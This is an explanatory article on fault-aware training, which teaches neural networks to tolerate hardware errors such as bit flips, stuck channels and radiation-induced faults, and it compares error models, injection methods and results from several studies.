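# Fault-Aware Training: Teaching Neural Networks to Tolerate Predictable Hardware Errors

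## How hardware faults change the numbers inside a neural network

Fault-aware training prepares a neural network to run on hardware that produces errors. During training, engineers deliberately corrupt some of the network's numbers in the ways they expect the chip to, and the network learns to give good answers anyway. The approach suits devices that run on very little power, aircraft and spacecraft that fly through radiation, and cars or medical equipment in which a wrong answer could injure someone. The engineers must know either the statistics of the errors (for instance, that one stored bit in a thousand is wrong) or exactly which parts of a particular chip are broken.

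### The numbers and where a chip keeps them

A neural network is a calculation done in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, become the input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the last layer produces one score for each possible label. Activations change with every input, while the weights hold what the network has learned and stay fixed after training.

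Training finds the weights by gradient descent. The computer runs examples through the network and measures the loss, which is how far the outputs are from the correct answers. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of repetitions, the network is ready for use, which is called inference.

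Much of this work now runs on accelerators, chips that specialize in multiplying and adding. According to *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021), these chips typically store weights in off-chip memory (DRAM) or in faster on-chip memory (SRAM), which also temporarily holds inputs and activations. An array of processing elements does the arithmetic. Each element multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running total in a small store called the accumulator. A network needs far more multiplications than a chip has processing elements, so each element performs many of them. In one accelerator design examined in *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020), a single element computes at least one entire channel of a layer's output (one of the grids of activations that an image-processing layer produces), so one broken element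 can spoil that channel for every image.

The location of a fault also determines how long a wrong value lasts. A wrong weight in memory distorts every calculation that uses it until someone reloads it. A wrong activation disappears when the chip moves on to the next input, unless the part that produced it is broken.

### Faults, errors and their causes

Reliability engineers distinguish a fault from an error. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the standard reference for these terms, defines an error as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault as the cause of an error. In neural network hardware, a fault is a physical defect or disturbance, such as a broken transistor, and an error is a wrong value that results from it. A fault can be dormant. For example, a memory cell that always reads 1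 does no harm while the correct value happens to be 1. An error need not become a failure either, because a network can compute a slightly wrong activation and still pick the right label. Fault-aware training leaves the faults in place and makes their errors less likely to change the network's answer.

Transient faults are temporary disturbances that leave the hardware intact, and the errors they cause are also called soft errors. Permanent faults are lasting defects that corrupt every computation using the damaged part. A common permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, which holds a bit, a cell or a whole output at one fixed value. Zahid and colleagues note that a transient fault can also cause persistent errors if it occurs in the configuration memory that determines how a field-programmable gate array, a type of chip, is wired.

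Particle strikes are the classic transient fault. Cosmic rays and alpha particles release electric charge as they pass through a circuit, and enough charge flips a stored bit. According to *V-ABFT* (2026), the charge needed fell sharply as manufacturers moved from 28-nanometer to 5-nanometer processes, so weaker particles can now flip bits.

As a chip ages with use, the voltage at which its transistors switch on gradually shifts, which slows the circuit until a signal arrives too late. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (2026) models a chip that compensates by raising its supply voltage a step whenever the delay exceeds the limit, over a simulated lifetime of, for example, ten years. Aging can also break wires, which causes permanent faults.

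Some chips leave the factory defective or become defective early in life. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate from Google's data centers that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests miss, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. Around 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, in which a program finishes normally and reports no problem but gives a wrong result. Among known defective processors, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 1,200 hours, far more than radiation causes. Incidents are rarer across a whole fleet. AEGIS, the detection system in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, identified 18 incidents and 13 faulty graphics processors in 35 million processor-hours. At that rate, a training run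 on 10,000 processors would have an incident about every eight days.

Engineers often lower the supply voltage on purpose, which sets it apart from the other causes. A chip's switching power varies with the square of the voltage, so a small reduction saves a good deal of energy. Below a certain voltage, however, memory cells begin to fail, and Stutz and colleagues report that the failure rate rises exponentially as the voltage drops further. Tolerating errors in 1 percent of stored bits would cut the energy of on-chip memory by roughly 30 percent. Lower voltage also slows the arithmetic circuits, and *DRIFT* (2026) describes how the resulting timing violations lead to incorrect results. Manufacturing variation largely determines which memory cells fail first, and a cell that fails at one voltage will probably fail at any lower one. Such errors fit neither category neatly, because the weak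 cell fails for as long as the voltage stays low and works again when it rises.

### How much damage one flipped bit does

The same hardware fault can be harmless or ruinous depending on how the chip represents numbers. Many accelerators use quantization, which stores weights or activations as integers of a few bits instead of floating-point numbers. Suppose training keeps every weight between −0.1 and 0.1, a practice known as weight clipping. An 8-bit signed integer has 127 positive values, so the step between neighboring weights is 0.1/127, or 0.000787. To store the weight 0.0507, the chip divides it by the step and drops the fraction, which gives 64. Reading it back gives 64 × 0.000787 = 0.0504. The difference, 0.0003, is the quantization error.

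Signed integers normally use two's complement, in which the lower seven bits have the place values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, the sign bit, counts for −128. The integer 64 is therefore 01000000. A single flip can change it as follows:

| Bit that flips | New integer | New weight | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bit (place value 1) | 65 | 0.0512 | 0.0008 |
| Fourth bit (place value 8) | 72 | 0.0567 | 0.0063 |
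| Seventh bit (place value 64) | 0 | 0 | 0.0504 |
| Sign bit (place value −128) | −64 | −0.0504 | 0.1008 |

The most harmful bit flip changes a number 128 times as much as the least harmful one. In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected size of the error when every bit flips independently with probability p, the bit error rate. For an integer of B bits, the variance of the error is p(1 − p)(4^B − 1)/3, in squared steps. With 8 bits and p = 1 percent, the standard deviation is nearly 15 steps, or 0.012 in the example above, and the sign bit alone accounts for three quarters of the variance. Bit errors at this rate disturb the weights much more than quantization does. Stutz and colleagues measured a signal-to-noise ratio of 33.6 decibels for 8-bit quantization alone. Flipping 1 percent of the bits lowered the ratio to −0.65 decibels, which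 means the errors were larger overall than the weights themselves.

Integer errors are still limited in size. However many bits flip, an 8-bit integer stays between −128 and 127, and the weight in the example stays within about 0.1 of zero. Floating-point numbers have no comparable limit. They work like scientific notation, with a sign, a mantissa that holds the digits, and an exponent that sets the scale as a power of two. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI that has eight exponent bits, flipping exponent bit j, counting from zero, multiplies the value by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1 (*TrainSDC*, 2026).

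In bfloat16, the weight 0.0504 used earlier has an exponent field of 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128, to about 1.7 × 10^37, which is far larger than every other term in the layer's sums. Flipping the next bit from 1 to 0 shrinks the weight to almost zero, a change of only 0.0504. Every number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so all ordinary weights are vulnerable to the first kind of error. Flips in the other fields are much safer. A sign flip changes a value by twice its magnitude, and *RangeGuard* (2026) shows that mantissa flips always change a value by less than its magnitude, even if every mantissa bit flips at once.

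The size of the error also depends on the number of exponent bits. The older float16 format has five, so flipping the top one multiplies the same weight by 65,536 and yields about 3,300, which is still a large error but far smaller than 10^37. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested language models by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing errors to measure their effect. Across three models and thirteen tasks, they found that specific exponent bits had the largest effect on how severe the corruption was in float16.

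Integer storage does not remove the problem completely, because the chip needs a step size to convert stored integers back into weights, and it often keeps a single floating-point step size for a whole layer. In a layer with a million 8-bit weights, a 32-bit step size makes up only four in every million stored bits, but a flip in its exponent rescales the entire layer. For this reason, Bacellar and colleagues rank practical quantized formats below pure integers but above floating point.

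The effect on accuracy varies widely. In *R2F*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) flipped random bits in the weights, inputs, outputs and intermediate values of three 8-bit networks that classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. Accuracy barely changed at bit error rates below 5 in a million. At 5 in 100,000, the most resilient network, ResNet18, lost 3.72 percent and another, SqueezeNet, lost 6.04 percent. Stutz and colleagues corrupted only the weights, in a network that sorts small images into ten classes (the CIFAR10 dataset). The network misclassified 4.36 percent of test images with no errors injected, 5.51 percent at a bit error rate of 0.05 percent, and 24.76 percent at a rate of 0.5 percent. The experiments differ in task, network and choice of corrupted values, and neither establishes a threshold that applies to networks in general.

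### The price of conventional protection

Computer designers usually protect memory with an error-correcting code. The most common kind, SECDED (single error correction, double error detection), typically adds eight check bits to every 64-bit word, which increases storage by one eighth. Each check bit records whether a particular group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the word, it recomputes these parities and compares them with the stored ones. If one bit is wrong, the pattern of mismatches shows which one, and the circuit flips it back. If two bits are wrong, the circuit can detect the error but not locate it. If three or more are wrong, it may flip a correct bit.

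This works well when errors are rare. The chance that a 64-bit word contains at least two errors is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − (1 − p)^64 − 64p(1 − p)^63

At p = 0.01 percent, the chance that a 64-bit word contains two or more errors, which SECDED cannot repair, is about 2 in 100,000. A network with a million 8-bit weights fills 125,000 words, so two or three of them would contain such errors. At p = 1 percent the chance is 13.5 percent, as Stutz and colleagues report, and nearly 17,000 words would be affected. Counting the check bits, which are stored in the same unreliable memory, raises the chance to about 16 percent. SECDED also protects only stored data, so it cannot help when a processing element multiplies two correct numbers and gets the wrong product. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes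 silent data corruption as escaping detection by such codes.

Triple modular redundancy also protects arithmetic. Three copies of a circuit perform the same computation, and a voting circuit passes on the majority result, so a fault in any one copy, transient or permanent, does not change the output. Zahid and colleagues calculate that the two additional copies and the voter increase computing and memory resources by over 200 percent. Designers of aircraft and other safety-critical systems often accept this overhead, but it is rarely practical in a battery-powered camera or drone. The extra circuits would also use far more energy than a designer could save by lowering the voltage.

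### Training as an alternative

Fault-aware training adjusts a network's weights to tolerate hardware errors instead of adding circuitry. Engineers first either write an error model, which specifies which values go wrong, how, and with what probability, or measure a fault map, which lists the faulty cells or units of one particular chip. At each training step, software applies errors from the error model or fault map to the network's weights or activations, runs the examples through the corrupted network, and computes the gradient of the loss. Gradient descent then moves toward weights that give correct answers despite the errors. Stutz and colleagues also run each batch through the clean network and combine the two gradients, so that the network stays accurate when there are no errors. The trained network is usually the same size as before and needs no additional hardware, so the extra computation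 happens during training.

Fault-aware training goes back to around 1990, when the worry was losing whole neurons, the individual units that make up a layer. *Comparative fault tolerance of parallel distributed processing networks*, an early study of two types of network, found that neither inherently tolerated such losses, despite their resemblance to brains. Training with intermittent, randomly selected faults, an idea the study credits to Carlo Séquin and Reed Clay (1990), could greatly improve their tolerance.

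In *Nets with Unreliable Hidden Nodes Learn Error-Correcting Codes* (1992), Judd and Munro trained small networks to reproduce which of eight inputs was active, passing the information through a middle layer of 30 units that randomly misfired, reversing the sign of their outputs. Networks trained with more frequent misfires performed better when units misfired in testing. Training had pushed the middle layer's patterns for different inputs further apart, so a few reversed units no longer turned one pattern into another. Error-correcting codes rely on the same principle, which these networks learned through ordinary training. When misfires followed a fixed pattern across the units, a small network needed an additional, fault-free layer to decode the result.

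At about the same time, Murray and Edwards, in *Synaptic Weight Noise During MLP Learning Enhances Fault-Tolerance, Generalisation and Learning Trajectory*, added random noise of up to 40 percent to each weight during training. They showed mathematically that, on average, the noise adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the square of each weight times the square of the output's sensitivity to it. Training therefore avoids solutions that depend heavily on a few weights. When they deleted random weights afterward, the networks trained with noise lost accuracy more gradually. Training with noise also raised the accuracy of one network, which judged whether a patch of a photograph showed an eye, from 67.9 to 75.4 percent on unfamiliar images. The networks were tiny by current standards, and the tolerance to deleted weights was measured on the training examples.

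## From a physical fault to an error model that can be injected

Fault-aware training injects errors at almost every step, so the error model has to be a rule that software can apply quickly. Closer imitations of the hardware are too slow. One method runs the network's actual program on a graphics processor (GPU) and corrupts the result of a single machine instruction. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* that one such injection can take several minutes, while their training procedure makes about 3.75 million. At one minute each, those injections would take about seven years. Engineers therefore use slow simulations and measurements on real chips to learn what a fault does to a network's weights or activations, then write a short rule that produces similar damage directly.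 The right rule depends on the hardware, the kind of fault and the order in which the chip does its calculations.

### Memory cells at low voltage

Stutz and colleagues base their low-voltage model on measurements of 32 SRAM arrays in an accelerator with 14-nanometer transistors. Engineers lowered the supply voltage in steps and counted every cell that returned the opposite of the bit written to it. The counts give the bit error rate p at each voltage below the safe minimum.

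This rate is p = p_flt × p_err, where p_flt is the probability that a cell is faulty at a given voltage and p_err is the probability that a faulty cell gives a wrong value on a particular access. If 2 percent of cells are faulty and each errs half the time, 1 percent of the bits are wrong at any moment. Stutz and colleagues set p_err to 100 percent, which they describe as the worst case, so p equals p_flt.

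To inject errors at a bit error rate p, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every stored bit and flips the bit if the number is at most p. A bit whose number is 0.004 flips at error rates of 0.5 and 1 percent, but not at 0.1 percent. Raising p while keeping the same random numbers therefore imitates one chip at falling voltages, because the bits that were already wrong stay wrong and more are added. Drawing new numbers imitates a different chip, with its weak cells in other places. In a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, an error rate of 1 percent means about 440,000 flipped bits.

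Stutz and colleagues also report measurements of three chips that can be used to check these assumptions. Each row below is one chip at one voltage. The last two columns give the share of that chip's errors that turn a 0 into a 1 and the share that are persistent.

| Chip | Bit error rate | Errors that turn 0 into 1 | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 2.74% | 46% | 45% |
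| 2 | 0.14% | 85% | 7% |
| 2 | 1.01% | 81% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.71% | 73% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.60% | 83% | 35% |
| 3 | 2.30% | 79% | 9% |

The model treats flips in both directions as equally likely. That is roughly true of chip 1, but on chips 2 and 3 between 73 and 85 percent of errors turn a 0 into a 1. These chips do more harm to a weight whose important bits are 0 than to one whose important bits are 1.

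The assumption that faulty cells always err fits less well. Stutz and colleagues describe most errors as persistent, but in their own figures persistent errors make up less than half of the total in every row, and only 7 percent in one. Many weak cells apparently fail on some accesses and work on others. This matters little for a network trained on newly drawn errors at every step, but it makes a fault map of a particular chip less reliable for predicting that chip's later errors.

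Chip 2 also breaks the assumption that errors are independent, because its faulty cells line up along columns of the memory. The measured array is 128 bits wide, so a row holds sixteen 8-bit weights and each column holds the same bit position of every sixteenth weight. If a bad column holds sign bits, a large group of weights can change sign together. Under the independent model at p = 1 percent, any one sign bit has only a 1 percent chance of flipping. The difference shows in the results of Stutz and colleagues, where networks trained on independent errors did about as badly on chip 2 at an error rate of 1.08 percent as on chip 1 at 2.75 percent.

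They kept the simpler model anyway, because a more detailed one would require laboratory measurements of every chip, and a network trained on the quirks of a few chips might do poorly on others.

The same memory also holds inputs and activations. Stutz and colleagues corrupt the input once, before the first layer, and the activations after every block of layers, with new random errors each time. This only approximates a real accelerator, where engineers tailor the movement of data to the network and chip.

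### A broken unit in an FPGA accelerator

A permanent fault in the arithmetic circuits needs a different rule. Zahid and colleagues work with FINN, a publicly available design for running networks with one- or two-bit weights and activations on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs).

In FINN, each processing element handles whole filters, the small grids of weights that slide across a layer's input, so it computes whole output channels. A fault in the element's multipliers, adders or weight memory will most likely cause an error in its accumulator. The element then compares the accumulated sum with stored thresholds to produce an activation, and a fault in the comparison circuit changes the activation directly. Zahid and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every activation in the channel takes the same wrong value, and call this a channel stuck-at error.

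The damage also depends on how the accelerator divides the work among its processing elements. In one version of FINN, each layer has its own processing elements, so a broken element affects only that layer. In the other, a single group of elements computes all the layers in turn, so a broken element can corrupt channels in several layers.

Faults in the links between layers produce a different pattern. FINN sends activations to the next layer one pixel at a time, with the values from all channels together. A fault in the queue that carries them can therefore corrupt one pixel in every channel, which is the pixel stuck-at error. A broken processing element would cause the same pattern in an accelerator where each element computed one pixel for all channels, so the right error model depends on the accelerator's design as well as the defect.

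To inject either pattern, the software draws one random number for each channel or pixel position and applies the outcome to all the activations in that group. One-bit activations can only be −1 or 1, so with an injection probability of 5 percent, a group has a 2.5 percent chance of being stuck at each value. With two-bit activations, FINN's possible stuck values are −1, 0 and 1. A real broken element would damage the same channel for every image, but the software draws separately for each image in a training batch, so the network trains with many different broken elements instead of one.

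The small number of possible errors also makes exhaustive testing practical. Zahid and colleagues took an ordinarily trained network with one-bit weights and activations, which classified 84.57 percent of CIFAR10 images correctly, and held each channel in turn at −1 and at 1. This took 3,840 tests for the 1,920 channels in the eight layers tested. The worst channel held at −1 reduced accuracy to 76.33 percent, while the worst held at 1 reduced it to 50.83 percent. Most earlier work on permanent faults had considered only units stuck at zero, and these results suggest that the stuck value can matter a great deal.

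The error model probably exaggerates the effects of many real defects. For example, a fault in a low-order bit of an adder might change a few activations and leave the rest of the channel correct. For a safety test, overestimating the damage is better than underestimating it.

### Radiation and graphics processors

On a GPU, a particle strike is brief, but it can damage many results at once. GPUs run threads, which are small streams of instructions, in groups of 32. A strike on the circuit that schedules a group can corrupt the work of all its threads, and Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues describe how the wrong values spread through a layer's output. They group the damage by its shape:

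- a single wrong value
- a row or column of wrong values
- a rectangular block
- wrong values at random positions

*Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues, 2022) took these patterns from earlier studies that exposed GPUs to neutron beams or simulated faults in a detailed description of the circuits. During training, the software picks a random layer and one of the patterns, then corrupts the layer's output in that pattern. In the later work, it multiplies the affected values by a random factor whose size grows as training proceeds. Injecting the errors lengthened a 50-minute training run by about 20 minutes.

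A single flipped bit is a poor substitute for these patterns, partly because much of a GPU's circuitry serves many threads at once, so one fault can corrupt several values. The network's arithmetic also spreads errors. With a 3 by 3 filter, one wrong input value enters up to nine sums in every output channel, and one wrong weight enters every sum in its channel. Cavagnero and colleagues found that injecting single bit flips had no visible effect on training. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues report that training on single wrong values did not make networks more reliable, while training on blocks of wrong values alone protected them as well as training on all the patterns together.

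The tensor-level model (a tensor is an array of numbers, such as a layer's output) misses some effects of real faults. A real fault can turn a floating-point number into infinity or into NaN ("not a number", the code for an undefined result). Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single NaN can ruin a whole calculation. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected tensor-level errors that never produced a NaN, and they had to add a filter to the network to remove such values. Their instruction-level tests corrupted only the results of floating-point instructions, so they did not crash programs, whereas strikes on real hardware sometimes do.

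To see how much these omissions matter, they placed two GPUs in a neutron beam at the ChipIR facility in Didcot, UK, where fifty hours corresponded to about 570,000 years of natural exposure. The network they tested combined fault-aware training with several design changes, including an upper limit on activations. In instruction-level simulation on CIFAR10, these measures cut the share of faults that changed the predicted class from 10.65 to 0.10 percent, a factor of 106. In the beam, the rate of such errors fell by a factor of about 3.5 on one GPU. On the other, it fell by a factor of 1.2 with the chip's error-correcting code off and 2.7 with it on.

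The two measurements are not strictly comparable, since the simulation measures the outcomes of chosen faults and the beam test measures failures over time from faults anywhere on the processor. Even so, the simulated figure poorly predicted the gain on real hardware. The beam results also exclude faults in the separate memory chips on the board, because the narrow beam missed them.

### Bursts of flipped bits

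Stored weights also suffer from particle strikes, and here the independent model fails in another way. As memory cells shrink, one particle becomes more likely to flip several neighboring cells, which engineers call a multi-bit upset. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, model this with a power law. The probability that a strike flips m consecutive bits is

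P(m) = m^(−2.2) / 1.49, for m from 1 to 256,

where dividing by 1.49 makes the probabilities add up to one. The software chooses a random position in the stored weights, draws a burst length from this distribution, and flips that many bits in a row.

Under this model, 67 percent of strikes flip one bit, 15 percent flip two and 6 percent flip three. The median is 1 but the mean is 2.65, because bursts of eight or more bits, though only 4.9 percent of strikes, account for 42.9 percent of all flipped bits. In a network with a million 8-bit weights, flipping 1 percent of the bits independently takes 80,000 errors. Under the burst model, about 30,000 strikes flip as many bits, concentrated in fewer weights and memory words. SECDED is less effective against these errors because it can repair only one wrong bit in a word.

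Ma and Bloom chose the exponent of 2.2 so that about 33 percent of strikes would flip more than one bit, rather than fitting it to measured burst lengths. That share lies between the values a 2010 simulation study of memory found for 45-nanometer cells (29.1 percent) and 32-nanometer cells (38.5 percent). A single simulated quantity therefore determines the whole distribution, including the long bursts that cause much of the damage.

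Their own tests show which conclusions depend on this choice. They compared SECDED with their method, which combines fault-aware training with software that repairs weights and activations while the network runs. They measured how many wrong bits a network could accumulate before its prediction error rose by 5 percent. Their method tolerated 0.75 times as many as SECDED when 10 percent of strikes flipped several bits, 1.16 times as many at 33 percent, and 1.31 times as many at 40 percent. The maximum burst length had little effect, as changing it by a factor of 32 kept the ratio between 1.12 and 1.16.

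Another simplification is that Ma and Bloom flip bits with consecutive addresses, but memory designers scatter neighboring cells among different words so that a burst leaves only one or two errors in each word. Ma and Bloom acknowledge that their model is therefore too harsh on SECDED.

The model also needs a rate of strikes, which depends on where the hardware operates. In low Earth orbit, Ma and Bloom use about one flipped bit per million per day, so 0.1 percent of the bits would be wrong after 1,000 days if nothing reloaded the weights. Flying for 10,000 hours in an airliner at an altitude of 12 kilometers would corrupt only four bits in ten million, too few to noticeably affect even an unprotected network.

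A training rule does not always have to match the expected errors closely. Ma and Bloom trained their networks with cruder damage, setting a consecutive quarter of the weights in each row to zero or reversing the signs of 15 percent of them. Training with the exact burst model at a similar severity changed the average excess error in their tests by only 3.3 percent, and the better choice varied between datasets. All these networks also had the repair software, which may have hidden some of the difference.

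### Faults inside the arithmetic circuits

Flipping bits only in stored weights or finished activations does not cover faults in values that exist briefly during a calculation. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) studied these faults in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* by simulating an accelerator at the level of its registers, the small stores that hold a value from one clock cycle to the next. The accelerator is a systolic array, a grid of processing elements in which weights stay in place while activations move across and partial sums move down. Weights and activations have 8 bits, while the sums have 32 to prevent overflow. A final circuit reduces each completed sum to 8 bits by dropping its lowest bits and clipping any result still out of range.

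For each test image, the simulation first ran without faults and then ran repeatedly with one bit flipped in a random register at a random moment. Flips in the 8-bit registers rarely changed the predicted class. The 32-bit accumulators were the most vulnerable:

| Network and task | Accuracy without faults | Accumulator flips that changed the predicted class, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
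| LeNet (a small image classifier), handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR10 photographs | 70.8% | 30% |

Jonckers and colleagues say the accumulators are vulnerable because a 32-bit number can change by much more than an 8-bit one, and because a value stays in the accumulator for a long time while the chip adds to it. They attribute the difference between the two LeNet results mainly to accuracy, since a smaller error can change the output of a less confident network.

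These faults are so damaging because many of them force an activation to one end of its range. Suppose the final circuit drops the lowest 8 bits of a 32-bit sum. A flip in one of those bits changes the activation by at most one step, and a flip in one of the next 7 bits changes it by 1 to 64 steps. A flip in any of the remaining 17 bits, more than half of the total, pushes the result past the 8-bit limit, and clipping sets it to 127 or −128. Some of these flips are harmless, for example when a negative sum becomes more negative and the next function replaces it with zero. But an error model that flips random bits of finished 8-bit activations would make large errors too rare, because only one flip in eight changes the activation by 128 steps.

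A tensor-level rule could include these faults by occasionally setting an activation to its highest or lowest value. Jonckers and colleagues did not inject faults at the tensor level in the same networks, so the size of the understatement remains unmeasured. They also tested only small networks because register-level simulation is slow.

Some error models leave out large errors by design. *AFarePart* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that divides a network's layers among several accelerators, using fault injection to choose a division that keeps accuracy high. In its example setup, weights and activations have 16 bits, and each of the lowest 4 bits flips with a probability of 20 percent. Despite this high rate, a value changes by at most 15 steps, even if all four bits flip. A flip of the top bit would change it by 32,768 steps.

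Debnath and colleagues justify their milder error model by stating that errors in the lowest bits are more common in low-power systems, but they cite no measurement of this. The chip profiles of Stutz and colleagues give little support for this claim in memory, where a faulty column can hold sign bits as easily as low ones. A division of layers that scores well under the milder model could still fail when a single sign bit flips.

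## Training on errors in computed activations

One way to apply these error models in training is to corrupt the activations a network computes as it runs. When activations are stored in low-voltage memory, the errors are scattered bit flips, much like those in stored weights. Faults in the arithmetic units usually cause more structured errors, such as the stuck channels and pixels of the FINN accelerator or the blocks of wrong values that a particle strike can cause on a GPU. To train against these patterns, software overwrites parts of a layer's output before the next layer uses it.

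### The error injection layer

Zahid and colleagues packaged this step as an error injection layer. Engineers insert it after an activation function or after pooling, which shrinks a grid of activations. The layer replaces some of the activations it receives with wrong values and passes on the rest unchanged. When engineers switch it off, it passes on all of them unchanged.

A second array, filled with random numbers between 0 and 1, determines which activations the layer replaces. If an activation can take M possible values and the injection probability is p, the layer splits the range from 0 to p into M equal slices, one for each value. An activation whose random number falls in a slice takes that slice's value. If the number is p or higher, the activation keeps its computed value. With one-bit activations and p = 5 percent, a random number below 0.025 sets the activation to −1, and a number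 between 0.025 and 0.05 sets it to 1.

The threshold formula that Zahid and colleagues printed does not produce this equal split. It sets the upper edge of slice j, counting from zero, at p × j/(M − 1). The first slice then runs from 0 to 0, so its value never occurs, and in the one-bit case every injected error takes the second value. In their worked example, each value has a 2.5 percent chance, so the intended edge must be p × (j + 1)/M.

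To produce a stuck channel or a stuck pixel, the layer uses the same random number for every activation in that group.

When the injection layer replaces an activation with a constant, the original activation no longer affects the loss, so the layer passes back a zero gradient at that position. The filter that produced a stuck channel therefore receives no gradient from that channel for that image. Later layers still receive gradients, computed with the wrong value in place, so their weights adjust to rely less on any one channel. The filters behind the surviving channels also receive gradients, which train them to supply some of the missing information.

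### How many layers to corrupt at once

Zahid and colleagues tried two schedules. In the first, every injection layer was active throughout training. In the second, only one was active in each epoch (one pass through the training images). They ran both schedules, and ordinary training for comparison, for 1,000 epochs.

The table shows their results on CIFAR10 for the network with one-bit weights and activations. The last column gives the accuracy when one channel is stuck, for the channel and value that lower accuracy the most.

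| Training | Injection probability | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 84.57% | 50.83% |
| All layers at once | 5% | 82.57% | 81.32% |
| One layer per epoch | 5% | 85.07% | 81.26% |
| One layer per epoch | 10% | 84.75% | 82.43% |
| One layer per epoch | 15% | 84.25% | 82.09% |

With a 5 percent probability of corrupting each channel, both schedules raised worst-case accuracy by about 30 points. Corrupting all layers at once lowered clean accuracy by two points, while corrupting one layer per epoch did not lower it. A likely reason is that corrupting all layers does more damage. The eight layers tested have 1,920 channels in total, so corrupting them all at once sticks about 96 channels for every image, although the test sticks only one. Corrupting a single layer sticks about three channels in the smallest layers and 26 in the largest.

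Clean accuracy even rose by half a point. Zahid and colleagues attribute this to regularization, meaning that the errors keep the network from fitting the training images too closely. They don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so a difference this small could be chance, though the 30-point gain is far too large for that.

The gain depends on the network used for comparison. In the earlier study *Efficient Error-Tolerant Quantized Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), Gambardella, Kappauf and colleagues trained the same one-bit design on the same images in the ordinary way. Their version reached 79.22 percent accuracy without errors and never fell below 73.01 percent with one channel stuck. Zahid and colleagues' ordinarily trained version was five points more accurate without errors but 22 points less accurate in the worst case. Two ordinarily trained copies of one design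 can therefore differ greatly in fault tolerance, and their accuracy without errors does not predict the difference.

The method also worked on ImageNet, a harder task. Zahid and colleagues used an older low-precision network, DoReFa-Net, with an injection probability of 2.5 percent. Worst-case accuracy rose from 22.80 to 49.92 percent, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 54.16 to 54.19 percent. Easier tasks left less room for improvement. For a network that recognizes traffic signs, worst-case accuracy rose from 95.89 to 98.00 percent.

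### Dropout as a comparison

Injecting stuck channels resembles dropout, a common technique that sets random activations to zero during training to reduce overfitting. A variant called Dropout2D sets whole channels to zero. Unlike the injection layer, both versions of dropout scale up the surviving activations to compensate for the missing ones, and neither can produce a stuck pixel. If Dropout2D protected a network equally well, engineers would not need an error model of their hardware.

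Zahid and colleagues trained networks both ways and tested them against single stuck channels and single stuck pixels. The table gives worst-case accuracy on CIFAR10 for three of the networks.

| Network (weight bits, activation bits) | Test error | Ordinary training | Injection of the matching error | Dropout2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | Stuck channel | 50.83% | 81.26% | 80.14% |
| 1, 2 | Stuck channel | 64.41% | 84.78% | 85.07% |
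| 2, 2 | Stuck channel | 67.98% | 86.07% | 86.33% |
| 1, 1 | Stuck pixel | 79.83% | 83.60% | 81.14% |
| 1, 2 | Stuck pixel | 64.93% | 86.55% | 82.48% |
| 2, 2 | Stuck pixel | 71.34% | 88.00% | 83.71% |

Dropout2D protected against stuck channels as well as the injection layer did. Its worst case was better in four of the five networks that Zahid and colleagues compared, including two with finer activations, whose stuck values can be as large as 7 or 15. This surprised them because dropout only inserts zeros, and they did not explain it. Losing a channel's information may matter more than which wrong value replaces it, in which case a network that can do without any one channel could also cope with a stuck one.

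The injection layer outperformed Dropout2D against stuck pixels on all three networks, by 2.5 to 4.3 points. Dropout2D never damages one position across all channels, so networks trained with it don't encounter that pattern during training. It still helped a great deal, giving the network with one-bit weights and two-bit activations about four fifths of the improvement that came from injecting the matching pattern.

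The comparison is flawed because the two methods used different schedules. Zahid and colleagues write that the Dropout2D runs copied the schedule with every layer active at once, whereas the injection results in the table come from the schedule with one active layer per epoch. This difference could have widened or narrowed the gap. The results support matching the error model to the hardware, but they also suggest that a crude substitute provides much of the benefit when the real error pattern is unknown.

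### Triplicating only the critical channels

Fault-aware training can also reduce the hardware needed for conventional protection. Triple modular redundancy protects every channel, but most channels do little harm when they fail. Gambardella and colleagues proposed selective channel replication, which triplicates only the channels whose failure would lower accuracy by more than the application can tolerate. Engineers identify these channels by testing the network with each channel stuck in turn and ranking the channels by how much accuracy is lost.

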